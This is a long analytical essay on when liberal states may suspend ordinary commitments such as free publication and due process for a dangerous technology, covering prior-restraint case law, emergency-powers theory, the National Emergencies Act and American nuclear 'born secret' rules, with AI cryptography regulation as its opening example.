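# When a dangerous technology is used to justify suspending liberal commitments: nuclear secrecy, cryptography controls and advanced AI

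## The ordinary commitments and the tests for departing from them

As of December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold security clearances before they do sensitive code-breaking research, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

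The dispute raises an older question about when a liberal state, one whose government answers to law and to individual rights, may decide that a single technology is too dangerous for its ordinary rules. In 1946 the US Congress decided that nuclear weapons were, and made a whole category of information secret by statute. From the 1970s to the 1990s American officials tried to control encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages private, and in the 2010s they stopped funding certain experiments on viruses. Advanced AI is the latest technology to raise the question.

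Six commitments recur in these episodes:

- Free inquiry and publication. A researcher picks a problem and prints the result without asking an official.
- Private enterprise. People may own, build and sell things, and the state does not choose who enters an industry.
- Privacy. Officials need a reason particular to a person, and usually a warrant, before they read that person's messages.
- Due process. Anyone who loses liberty, property or a livelihood to the state hears why, and can contest it before someone impartial.
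- Equal treatment of foreigners. A lawful resident from abroad works in the laboratory under the same rules as the citizen at the next bench.
- Public government. The state publishes its rules, and officials answer for them.

None of these commitments was ever absolute. Equal treatment of foreigners is probably the weakest, since every liberal state reserves the vote and some defence jobs for its citizens. Public government matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests, because due process depends on it. A company can hardly contest a rule it has never seen. Jim VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the agency's little-known scrutiny of unreleased AI models to "a secret regulatory regime". If the comparison is fair, due process is at risk there too.

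### Regulation and exception

An exception is a rule that sets aside one of these commitments for one technology. Strictness is a poor guide to whether a rule is an exception. An American company with a new drug must persuade the Food and Drug Administration, through years of trials, that the drug is safe and effective before selling it. But the company chose the drug, owns it, and may publish its chemistry at any time. The agency applies a published standard, gives reasons when it refuses, and may have to defend them in court. Aircraft certification works in much the same way. The manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration that a design is airworthy, but aerodynamics textbooks remain publicly available.

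If the government declared the drug's chemistry secret, forbade the company's own chemists to discuss it, and withheld its reasons, that would be an exception, even if patients got the drug sooner.

Distinguishing a departure from ordinary practice requires a baseline, and that baseline changes over time. Before 1938, American law let companies sell most new medicines without prior approval. A manufacturer at the time could have called drug approval an exception to free enterprise, with some justification, but hardly anyone would now. A rule that began as a departure can therefore seem normal a generation later, and people proposing the next departure can cite it as ordinary practice.

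Film licensing is a borderline case of departing from an ordinary commitment. For much of the twentieth century, Maryland and several other American states required cinema owners to submit every film to a board of censors and get a licence before showing it, though novels needed no such approval. This resembled an exception to free publication made for one technology, but the boards worked under published statutes and exhibitors could appeal. The Supreme Court had also held in 1915 that films were not part of the press, and did not reverse itself until 1952, so between those years the boards set aside no commitment that the courts recognised. Even in 1965, the Court still believed that movies differed from other means of communication, according to *Freedman v. Maryland*, an article from Middle Tennessee State University.

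### The idea of an exceptional technology

The term technological exceptionalism developed in internet law. In 1996 the judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on the law of cyberspace that cyberspace law made about as much sense as a "law of the horse". Many lawsuits involve horses, but courts decide them under the general law of contract, property and injury. Some early internet enthusiasts held the opposite view, that no existing state could rightly govern the network.

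Ryan Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, looked for a position between them that would fit robots. He defined a technology as exceptional when its arrival in general use requires a systematic change to law or legal institutions to keep an existing balance of values or, if necessary, to replace it. This requires more than a few new statutes, since dozens of American states already had laws about robots, but less than a breakdown of the legal order. Railways qualify because they hastened the spread of negligence as the measure of liability for accidents. The smallpox vaccine qualifies because it helped bring about a central part of the modern administrative state, and radio because it got its own federal commission.

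In most of those cases, though, the law changed so that the old values could survive. A technology can be exceptional in Calo's sense and need only a new agency and a new liability rule. The history of nuclear secrecy and encryption controls requires a different definition, because their advocates wanted something else. In this history, technological exceptionalism is the claim that one technology differs so much from others that ordinary rules should not govern it. Someone can accept Calo's definition without accepting this claim.

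Meg Leta Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, argues for abandoning the idea of exceptionalism altogether. If a technology's own features drive the law, then the same sequence should appear wherever the technology arrives: it strains the social order, existing law falls short, and the necessary changes follow. Jones compares the printing press, cameras, computers, the internet and drones across different cultures, and finds their histories too varied and too political to fit that sequence. She also repeats the law professor Tim Wu's remark that exceptionalism depends on what one thinks the thing is an exception to, which is the baseline problem again.

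Her evidence counts against the idea that a technology forces a country to adopt a particular law. A government can still admit that it had a choice and defend secrecy as the better option, but it can no longer claim that it had no alternative. That matters because officials like to make this claim. Calo has since moved somewhat closer to her view. In a conversation with Justin Hendrix (2025), *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, he said that the only exceptionalism he embraces concerns the perception that technology is different, not any actual difference.

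In *An elemental force*, the historian Gabrielle Hecht (2012) gave the name "nuclear exceptionalism" to the insistence, shared by Cold War hawks and anti-nuclear campaigners, that nuclear things differ in essence from ordinary ones. She followed uranium from African mines and found that what counted as nuclear changed over time. In 1957 South Africa won a seat on the board of the new International Atomic Energy Agency because of its uranium production. By 1968 the agency's inspection rules no longer counted mines and ore mills as principal nuclear facilities, and in 1972 uranium ore also dropped out of the category of "source material". South Africa, which by then had other nuclear facilities and wanted customers, had lobbied for the change.

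The physics of uranium did not change between 1957 and 1972, but its new label had large consequences. Once producers could trade yellowcake, the processed ore, as an ordinary commodity, Niger sold large amounts to Iraq and Libya, and also sold it to Pakistan. Hecht's history shows that a technology's danger does not determine which materials, people and facts an exception will cover, and that interested parties will try to widen or narrow the exception.

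### The legal tests

Courts examine what the government did, to whom, and what evidence it offered, but rarely whether the technology is exceptional. An invented case makes the tests easier to compare. A locksmith discovers that the most common front-door lock in the country opens with a strip of metal cut from a drinks can, and she writes up the method for a magazine. Before the issue appears, her state passes a law against publishing the method and asks a judge to block publication.

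In the United States that request faces the presumption against prior restraint, a government order that forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Minnesota allowed its courts to shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A judge used the law to shut down J.M. Near's *Saturday Press*, an antisemitic scandal sheet that accused Minneapolis officials of taking orders from gangsters. The Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes's opinion, which *Prior Restraint of Expression* reprints in shortened form, judged the law by its effect rather than its procedure. Publishers had to satisfy a judge that their charges were true and their motives good, or lose the paper, and Hughes called this "of the essence of censorship". Anyone Near had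 wronged could still turn to libel law. The four dissenters thought this was not a prior restraint, since the judge acted only after the paper had published and a court had found it a nuisance.

Hughes qualified the rule by writing that a government may block publication in advance in "exceptional cases", and his wartime example was "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". The example points to the best argument for prior restraint, which is that punishment after publication cannot undo the harm. Imprisoning an editor does not bring back the people who died when a ship was sunk, nor does it restore the secrecy of a dangerous technology once the details are published.

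Under *Near*, the judge should refuse the order to block the locksmith's article, because publishing it is very different from publishing a troopship's sailing date. Burglars may well use the article, but householders can fit another lock, and the state can prosecute burglary.

Forty years later the government tried to stop two newspapers from printing a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), usually called the Pentagon Papers case, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the government 6–3. In a very short unsigned opinion, the Court held that there is a heavy presumption against prior restraints and that the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. The Justices also wrote separately, and the sentence lawyers remember is from Justice Potter Stewart, who voted with the majority. He believed the government was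 right that some of the documents should stay secret, but he voted against it because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

Each word in that standard matters. The lock-picking article would not *surely* cause damage, because a reader would first have to decide to become a burglar, and for the same reason the damage would not be direct. It would be mostly reparable, at the cost of a new lock and an insurance claim, and it would fall on households, not on the nation. If the same lock secured every military armoury and replacements were a month away, the state's case would be much stronger, though the state would still struggle to show that publication would *surely* cause damage.

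Stewart's standard has limits as a precedent. Only one other Justice joined his opinion, so it was never the holding of the Court. Several Justices also gave weight to the absence of a statute authorising such an injunction, which leaves room to argue about the result when Congress has passed one.

Sometimes the state sets up a standing office and requires everyone to submit work to it. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) deals with that arrangement. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that the film would have got its licence; it prosecuted him anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and laid down three procedural safeguards for any such scheme:

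1. The censor has the burden of proving that the Constitution does not protect the film.
2. Any hold before a judge rules may only keep things as they are, and only for the shortest time that sound procedure allows.
3. A court must reach a final decision promptly.

The burden exists partly because, under the old scheme, a film stayed banned unless the exhibitor challenged the board, which took time and money. Freedman's own case took two years to reach the U.S. Supreme Court. Justice William O. Douglas, writing separately in *Freedman v. Maryland*, agreed with the result but wanted to end film censorship altogether. He objected that an injunction "substitutes punishment by contempt for punishment by jury trial".

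Suppose the state creates a Lock Safety Board and requires everyone who writes about locks to submit drafts to it. To satisfy *Freedman*, the board would have to clear the locksmith's article within days or go to court itself and bear the burden of proof. But the film censors in *Freedman* were looking for obscenity, which the Constitution does not protect. An accurate article about a lock is in no unprotected category, so the board would have no ground for rejecting it, even if its procedure were faultless.

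If the state drops the injunction and the board and just prosecutes people who publish, there is no prior restraint. An American court would probably still apply strict scrutiny, its test for laws that single out speech by its content. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to it, which in practice means that no less restrictive measure would work. Preventing burglary may well be a compelling interest, but the lock law isn't narrowly tailored. It silences people who warn householders as well as people who coach thieves. The state could instead require the manufacturer to recall the lock, or punish only those who publish with intent to help a burglar. And if thieves already share the trick among themselves, the ban mainly keeps householders from learning it.

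Courts in Germany, Canada and Britain, among others, use a test called proportionality, which has four steps in the form that the UK Supreme Court set out in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013). The court first asks whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, and reducing burglaries would be. It then asks whether the measure has a rational connection to that aim. The ban does, unless the method is already common knowledge. The third step, necessity, asks whether the state could use a less intrusive measure without giving up too much of the aim. This step is a serious problem for the state because the recall may be such a measure.

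The fourth step has no separate counterpart in strict scrutiny. Even when nothing milder would work, the court weighs the harm to the people whose rights the measure limits against the good the measure will actually do. If the ban would prevent a few dozen break-ins a year but leave millions of people trusting a lock that can be opened with a drinks can, it fails this step despite passing the other three.

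A ninety-day delay while the manufacturer ships replacements would be much more likely to pass the last two steps, and a British or German judge might well uphold it. In an American court, the same delay would still be a prior restraint, and the state would have to overcome the presumption against such restraints.

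## How liberal states authorise and limit emergency powers

Under both strict scrutiny and proportionality, a government stays within the ordinary law and has to argue its case before a judge. Governments that want an exception often say that the danger is too great or too imminent for the usual limits, and that officials need powers they don't normally have. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state can grant such powers and remain liberal. Most had war, rebellion or terrorism in mind, so their answers apply imperfectly to a dangerous technology.

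### Harm and liberty

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill held that the state may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. This harm principle still leaves the state wide powers, including some over speech. In Mill's example, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A published method for making a weapon falls between these cases because no mob is waiting to act on it, but it may give some reader an ability he lacked.

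Mill also thought the law could fairly require shops to record the name, address and purpose of anyone buying poison. But he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because this would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible for lawful users to get. He warned that governments abuse the power to prevent crime more readily than the power to punish it, since almost any freedom makes some crime easier. The warning exposes a gap in his harm principle, which doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. So someone who fears that encryption will help kidnappers can invoke the principle as easily as someone who fears an atomic bomb.

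The American political philosopher John Rawls set a stricter standard in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that a state may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty itself, so greater wealth or convenience never justifies the loss. Even when the state limits liberty to protect public order, it needs evidence and reasoning that citizens generally can accept. Exceptions made for a dangerous technology have trouble meeting that condition, because the government often wants to keep the evidence of danger secret. Rawls later gave political speech stronger protection, arguing that the state may restrict it only in a constitutional crisis, when free institutions can no longer work or take the steps needed to save themselves. A war or a wave of bombings does not automatically count as such a crisis.

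An argument about who should control weapon designs is political speech in this sense, even though a weapon design is not, and its author may need some technical detail to make it. Rawls's rule also has a loophole. A catastrophe that kills people ends their liberty too, so an official can describe nearly any restriction as one for liberty's sake. The rule doesn't determine how probable the catastrophe is or how much the restriction would help, and whether the description is fair depends on both.

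### Who decides

In the seventeenth century John Locke argued that the executive had a "prerogative" to act for the public good without the law's permission, and sometimes against the law. His example was pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. But he also warned that good rulers are the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors cite their actions as precedent. Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception*, an essay on American AI policy, repeats this warning.

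The German jurist Carl Schmitt used this concession to attack liberalism. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that general rules presuppose normal conditions. No legislature can list every emergency in advance, he reasoned, so somebody has to judge when normal conditions have ended, and that person holds the real power whatever the constitution says. As Owens and Pelizzo explain, Schmitt believed that constitutional provisions alone could not maintain order against a concrete danger. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933, which is a reason to be wary of where his argument can lead but does not refute it.

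A better reply to Schmitt is that a constitution can divide the decision. In the Roman Republic, the Senate could call for a dictator, but a consul made the appointment and could not choose himself, and the dictator had to leave office within six months. About ninety men held the post on those terms over three centuries. Schmitt's point still holds in a narrower form, because someone must decide what counts as "nuclear" material or "sensitive" research when a statute restricts it. Hecht's history of uranium shows how much can depend on that decision.

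In *Terror in the Balance*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) defend executive discretion on grounds of competence. They argue that once a government has made every reform that improves both security and liberty, more of one means less of the other. An emergency makes security worth more, so the government tightens its policies, and it relaxes them when the danger passes. They write, in a sentence that Ni Aolain quotes in her critical review, "[W]hen national emergencies strike, the executive acts, Congress acquiesces, and courts defer." They think courts should defer, because the executive has better information than judges and can act faster.

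This account, as Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) sets it out, assumes that the government makes no systematic errors, wants the welfare of the whole population, and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as it was to cut it. The Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference* doubts that a model of rational actors can describe real governments. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?* summarises Posner and Vermeule's fallback argument that even when the executive goes wrong, judges and legislators probably wouldn't improve matters. One reviewer of *Terror in the Balance* granted that officials mean well but still wanted judges to check that measures are reasonable, as they ordinarily do.

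Officials' competence is a weaker reason for deferring to them on technology than on terrorism. In 1946 the American government had employed most of the people who understood atomic bombs. But by the 1990s many of the best cryptographers worked in universities and companies, so officials had no obvious advantage in judging what a restriction would achieve.

### The expected-harm argument

Posner and Vermeule would let the government use any legal instrument that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. Their reasoning is easier to examine as an inequality. The state should restrict a technology if

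p × r × H > C + q × A

Here p is the chance of catastrophe without the restriction, H is the harm the catastrophe would do, and r is the share of the risk that the restriction removes. On the other side, C is the harm the restriction is certain to cause, such as lost research, q is the chance that officials abuse the new power, and A is the harm if they do.

Suppose H is 1,000 units of harm, p is 2%, C is 3, and q times A is 2, so a restriction imposes a burden of 5 units. The state should adopt a restriction that removes half the risk, because it prevents 10 units of expected harm, but one that removes only 5% of the risk prevents just 1 unit. A restriction breaks even when it removes a quarter of the risk. The technology is equally dangerous in every case, so an official who wants to justify a restriction must also show how much of the risk it would remove.

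The case for secrecy can also weaken over time. Keeping a discovery secret may remove half the risk while only one laboratory knows it, but very little once foreign scientists have worked it out, even though the burdens of secrecy continue. Another common mistake is to compare an emergency measure with doing nothing instead of with ordinary regulation. If ordinary safety regulation would remove 45% of the risk and secrecy would remove 50%, secrecy adds only 5 percentage points, which would not justify an extra burden of 5.

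Someone might set H at 1,000,000 for a war or an epidemic that threatened much of humanity. The restriction that removes 5% of the risk would then prevent 1,000 units of expected harm, far more than the 5 it causes. Even if p fell from 2% to one in 5,000, it would prevent 10 units, still twice the harm it causes. Few people can rule out a small chance of disaster from a powerful technology, so a large enough H seems to justify suspending almost any liberal commitment. An American judge reasoned partly along these lines in 1979, when he stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

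The harm from abuse may also be vast. A government with enough power to control a world-changing technology might use that power to stay in office permanently. If q is 1% and A is 500,000, the right-hand side rises to 5,003, and a benefit of 1,000 no longer justifies the restriction. It may also be that r is negative, because secrecy can keep a weakness from the people who would repair it, or push research into less careful countries. A huge H then counts just as heavily against the restriction, and if nobody can tell whether r is slightly above or below zero, a large H doesn't help them decide.

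Philosophers call the remaining difficulty Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon demands your wallet and threatens a disaster, then threatens a bigger one whenever you doubt him. Anyone who multiplies tiny probabilities by unlimited harms eventually pays. One response is to require better evidence for larger claims, so that p falls as H rises. People who worry about catastrophe can fairly answer that 2% is far higher than the mugger's odds, and that householders insure against smaller risks of fire. The objection has force against minute, unsupported probabilities, but very little when there is serious evidence for a few per cent.

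The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to the image of weighing liberty against security at all. In a 2003 article on "the image of balance", he pointed out that the people who lose liberty are often not the people who gain security. In the inequality, a loss of 3 spread over everyone looks the same as a loss of 3 that falls entirely on foreign-born physicists. Waldron also wanted evidence that a given loss of liberty improves safety. In *Safety and security* (2017), he complained that people define liberty with care but almost never say what they mean by security. H could count deaths, or include fear and national prestige, with very different results.

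In *Security and Liberty*, Vermeule (2014) replied that none of the critics had undermined the trade-off, and that some had only redefined liberty as part of security or the reverse. He is right that redefinition doesn't remove a hard choice. But Waldron's complaint about who bears the losses doesn't depend on how either term is defined, and it is a reason to look at each group's losses separately before adding anything up. The Brookings essay *Against a Crude Balance* observes that the image of a balance tends to return even after people have rejected it.

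### Breaking the law openly

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, predicts that officials who face a catastrophe will do whatever they think necessary, and that emergency measures written into law will tend to stay there. Gross would therefore keep ordinary legal prohibitions in place and leave officials to break them at their own risk. An official who does so admits it publicly, and voters or legislators then decide whether to punish her or ratify what she did, perhaps through a law that protects her from prosecution. Because she can't be sure they will ratify it, she has a reason to break the law only when the stakes are extreme.

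His example is a police force that tortures a suspect to find a bomb. Even if the public forgave the officers, foreign courts might not, since the international ban on torture has no emergency exception. Owens and Pelizzo quote an older British version of the idea, in which ministers break the law during an invasion and trust Parliament to pass an Act of Indemnity, which makes the illegal act lawful afterwards.

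Gross's model suits a single emergency act fairly well, but the public may be unable to judge an act that depends on secrecy. Suppose an official learns that tomorrow's issue of a journal will contain a working method for making a lethal virus spread more easily. No statute lets her stop it, so she seizes the copies overnight and explains herself in the morning. Voters can't tell whether she prevented a disaster or suppressed harmless research without knowing the method, and publishing it would defeat the purpose of the seizure. A small committee could read it for them, but most voters would then be relying on the committee's judgement. The model is worse suited to a secrecy programme that runs for decades, because no agency can employ thousands of reviewers on the understanding that each of them may go to prison.

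Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, also warned that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue may go on to stir up the fear that excuses it. He preferred to write emergency powers into the constitution and make them progressively harder to prolong.

### Votes and deadlines

Ackerman's scheme works in stages:

1. The executive may act alone for a week if the legislature is sitting, and for two weeks at most if it is not.
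2. A simple majority can then keep the emergency going for two or three months.
3. The next two months need the votes of 60% of legislators, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

Opposition members would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, and the executive would have to show those committees all its documents immediately. After about seven months, just over a fifth of the legislature could end the emergency. Knowing this should lead a president to use the powers sparingly from the start.

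Ackerman designed the scheme for terrorist attacks, which shock a country and then recede. It is a poor fit for permanent secrecy, because bomb designs are as dangerous after seven months as they were on the first day, and a minority could still release them. It is a good fit for a research pause, which supporters usually describe as time to find a better rule. *Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule, 2011) argues that Ackerman's ideas on emergency powers would defeat themselves. One practical reason to agree is that a simple majority could repeal the scheme during a panic if it were only a statute.

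A sunset clause is a milder device that ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The power's supporters must therefore assemble a majority to keep it and explain in public what it has achieved, whereas an ordinary statute stays in force until opponents assemble a majority to repeal it.

Legislatures usually renew emergency powers that are due to expire. After the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act as a six-month measure. It renewed or re-enacted versions of the Act until a permanent statute, passed in 2000, replaced them. The US Congress set expiry dates for sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. In 2015 the expiry of the other two gave critics the leverage to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and in March 2020 Congress let both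 provisions lapse. A deadline seems to help most when opponents are already organised and know how the power has been used, which is harder when the power is secret.

An executive may also be able to avoid the deadline. The American statute on export controls, which cover weapons-related goods and technical knowledge, has expired several times. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists six times since 1983 that presidents declared an emergency to keep the controls in force. The last of these emergencies began in 2001. Congress passed a permanent statute in 2018, as Harmonious Discourse notes, but the president renewed the emergency again in August 2025.

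### Derogation under international law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds most states, permits derogation, the declared and temporary suspension of some rights. Article 4 sets the conditions:

1. A public emergency must threaten "the life of the nation", and the government must proclaim it officially.
2. Each measure may go only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must respect the state's other international obligations and may not discriminate solely by race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin.
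3. Certain rights remain in force throughout, including the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, and freedom of thought and religion.
4. The government must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why. It must write again when the suspension ends.

This article allows states to suspend free expression and privacy in an emergency. It also does not list nationality among the prohibited grounds of discrimination, so it does little to protect a foreign researcher whom a laboratory excludes.

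In 1984 a group of legal experts met in Siracusa and wrote a detailed interpretation of the Covenant's rules on derogation. The resulting Siracusa Principles are not binding, but they set strict conditions. The threat must affect the whole population and endanger people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of its institutions. Economic trouble alone is not enough. A government may not derogate if the ordinary limits that the Covenant already permits, such as necessary restrictions on speech for national security, would be adequate. It also may not derogate "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger".

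That last condition conflicts with the expected-harm inequality, which counts a 2% chance of disaster even if the disaster is ten years away. Such a forecast would probably not justify a derogation under the Siracusa Principles, however good the evidence. People who favour early action object that waiting until a danger is imminent may mean acting too late. That objection is sound for published knowledge but much weaker for things a state can still seize or switch off later.

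Enforcement is weak. About a hundred governments declared emergencies over COVID-19 in the spring of 2020, and the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, complained that several states had restricted rights without sending the required notice.

### The National Emergencies Act

Until the 1970s the United States had no general procedure for ending an emergency. Little recounts that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect, the oldest of them Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Act requires the president to announce an emergency publicly and name the other statutes that supply the powers, since the Act itself grants none. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress could originally end it sooner by a majority vote in both chambers,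 without the president's signature.

The Supreme Court removed that check in 1983, when it ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not use votes of this kind to overrule the executive. As Diamond (2026) explains in *One Emergency After Another*, a president can now veto a resolution that ends an emergency, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. The yearly deadline does little to compensate, because the president both holds the power and renews it. In 2024, the stated reason for extending the emergency over the September 11 attacks was "Because the terrorist threat continues" (notice reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*). President Trump extended it again this September, according to Zhang (2026) in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*.

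The number of emergencies in force has grown steadily. Fortune (2019) reported 31 in January 2019, the Federation of American Scientists reported 38 in February 2021, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* later gave 48. Harmonious Discourse cites a Congressional Research Service count of 46 in autumn 2025 under the economic-powers statute alone, so the present total is probably about fifty. The oldest dates from November 1979 and concerns the hostage crisis in Iran. The Brennan Center's list shows five from the 1990s still in force in June 2026. It also includes a 1980 order on Iran that no president seems to have renewed or ended.

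Most of these emergencies freeze foreigners' assets or block trade, and some of the underlying disputes have lasted for decades. The totals are therefore better evidence of inertia than of domestic oppression, but they still count against Posner and Vermeule's assumption that governments relax emergency measures as readily as they tighten them.

Presidents' own restraint used to limit emergency declarations in ways the Act did not. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, found only five declarations before 2019 outside the economic-powers statute, and all five followed sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall. Congress voted to end it, he vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto. Presidents from 1981 to the start of Trump's second term declared about seven emergencies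 per four-year term, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists eleven in the first thirteen months of that second term.

Congress's one clear success came in 2023, when it voted to end the COVID-19 emergency and President Biden signed the resolution. Courts usually decline to decide whether an emergency exists, but they do decide what the emergency statutes allow. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs because the emergency statute he relied on did not allow them. Diamond points out that this approach is limited because some statutes require only a declared emergency, which leaves a judge with almost no standard to apply.

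The leading reform, the ARTICLE ONE Act, would reverse the current default by ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to approve it (POGO, *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote on Emergency Powers*). A Senate committee backed the bill 12–2 in 2019, and a House committee later passed a version by unanimous voice vote, the Niskanen Center reports. A new text of the bill dates from June (Rep. Roy's office, *ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026), and Somin was still calling for reform in November (*How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office expected that Congress would still approve most declarations if the bill passed, though it thought emergencies might be fewer or shorter, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019).

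### Evidence from other countries

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2016), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, found that about nine in ten countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions. In *Emergencies* (2022), they tested whether such provisions help by comparing how countries fared in natural disasters, allowing for the severity of each disaster. They found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, and that basic human rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

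The researchers did not expect the result on deaths. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The study can't prove that, since countries that give their executives sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals or more corrupt officials. A flood also differs from a weapon design, which a government may be able to keep from spreading. But the finding weakens the common assumption that a stronger executive at least makes people safer, so r in the inequality may be smaller than officials suppose.

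Legal limits on emergency powers have some effect, but governments sometimes break them. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found signs that constitutions constrained even governments that had taken power in military coups. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations of emergency and classed 115, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies.

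Their oddest result is that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where the constitution required a second chamber's approval. Part of the reason may be that an extra requirement is one more thing a government can violate. Some governments may also not ask for the chamber's approval because they expect it to refuse.

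## Nuclear information that is secret from its creation

Under American law, much information about nuclear weapons and nuclear fuel is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, without any official decision. This is one of the oldest American exceptions for a technology, and it has never depended on a declared emergency. Congress created it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, an ordinary statute with no expiry date, passed almost a year after the Second World War ended. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced that law but kept its secrecy rules nearly unchanged, and the later Act is still in force.

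Government information outside the nuclear field becomes secret only after an official reads a document, decides that its release would harm national security, and marks it. In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Quist describes the 1946 Act and its successor as the only American statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

### Restricted Data

The legal name for this information is Restricted Data. The 1954 Act defines it as "all data" on any of three subjects:

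1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material, which means plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. the use of that material to produce energy.

The 1946 definition was almost the same but omitted the word "design". Neither version specifies whose data it covers. Under the government's reading of the Act, a retired engineer who works out a better way to enrich uranium at home has therefore created Restricted Data. She risks prosecution if she tells anyone, although Energy Department officials told Congress in 1980 that the law did not punish someone in her position for possessing the data or require her to submit a draft for clearance.

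Because the statute itself makes the information secret, officials can only release it. The 1946 Act gave this power to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which could release data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". The 1954 Act allowed release whenever there was no "undue risk", so officials could accept a small danger for the sake of science or industry. It also required the Commission to keep reviewing the data it held. Data mainly about the military use of weapons can move into a category called Formerly Restricted Data if the Defense Department agrees. Despite the name, these data stay secret, and only the handling rules change.

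The penalties depend on intent. Under the 1954 Act, someone who disclosed Restricted Data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation could face life imprisonment or death, if the jury recommended it. Someone who only had "reason to believe" that the data would be used that way faced up to ten years. The Attorney General can also ask a court to forbid a disclosure in advance, a statutory power that the government lacked in the Pentagon Papers case.

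The 1946 Act also suspended private enterprise in the nuclear industry. Only the government could own fissionable material or the plants that produced it, and companies worked as its contractors. From 1954 companies could build and own reactors under licence, but they had to lease the fuel until Congress let them own it in 1964. Licensing and inspection therefore replaced the state monopoly on material after eighteen years, while the secrecy rules have lasted eighty.

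### What Congress intended

The first draft of the 1946 Act favored openness. Senator Brien McMahon introduced it in December 1945, when many physicists feared that the War Department meant to keep its wartime controls over their work. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, warned that the country would lose its scientific lead unless research was free. McMahon's bill provided for "free dissemination" of basic science and let the new Commission restrict only "related technical information", within the limits of the existing Espionage Act.

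*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, traces how that promise disappeared over four months of hearings. Senators could not find a workable line between science and technique. The number of neutrons that a splitting uranium atom releases, for example, is a fact of nature and also something a bomb designer needs. News of Soviet spying on atomic projects in Canada and the United States broke early in 1946. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, told the senators that the Espionage Act did not cover, among other things, military information that private persons discovered for themselves. By April the section called "Dissemination of Information" had been renamed "Control of Information", and the category of Restricted Data had replaced the distinction between science and technique.

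The senators wrote no sunset clause, although they did not expect secrecy to work for long. They wrote in their report that "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers the world over", and that the protection secrecy gave grew weaker every day.

In a study for the House committee, Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, concluded that the idea grew naturally out of the war, when everything about the bomb project was secret, including its existence. The 1946 definition carried that secrecy into peacetime, and the Commission treated nuclear data as born secret without using the phrase. Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), the fullest history of American nuclear secrecy, likewise treats that secrecy as something people built and fought over, not as a consequence of physics.

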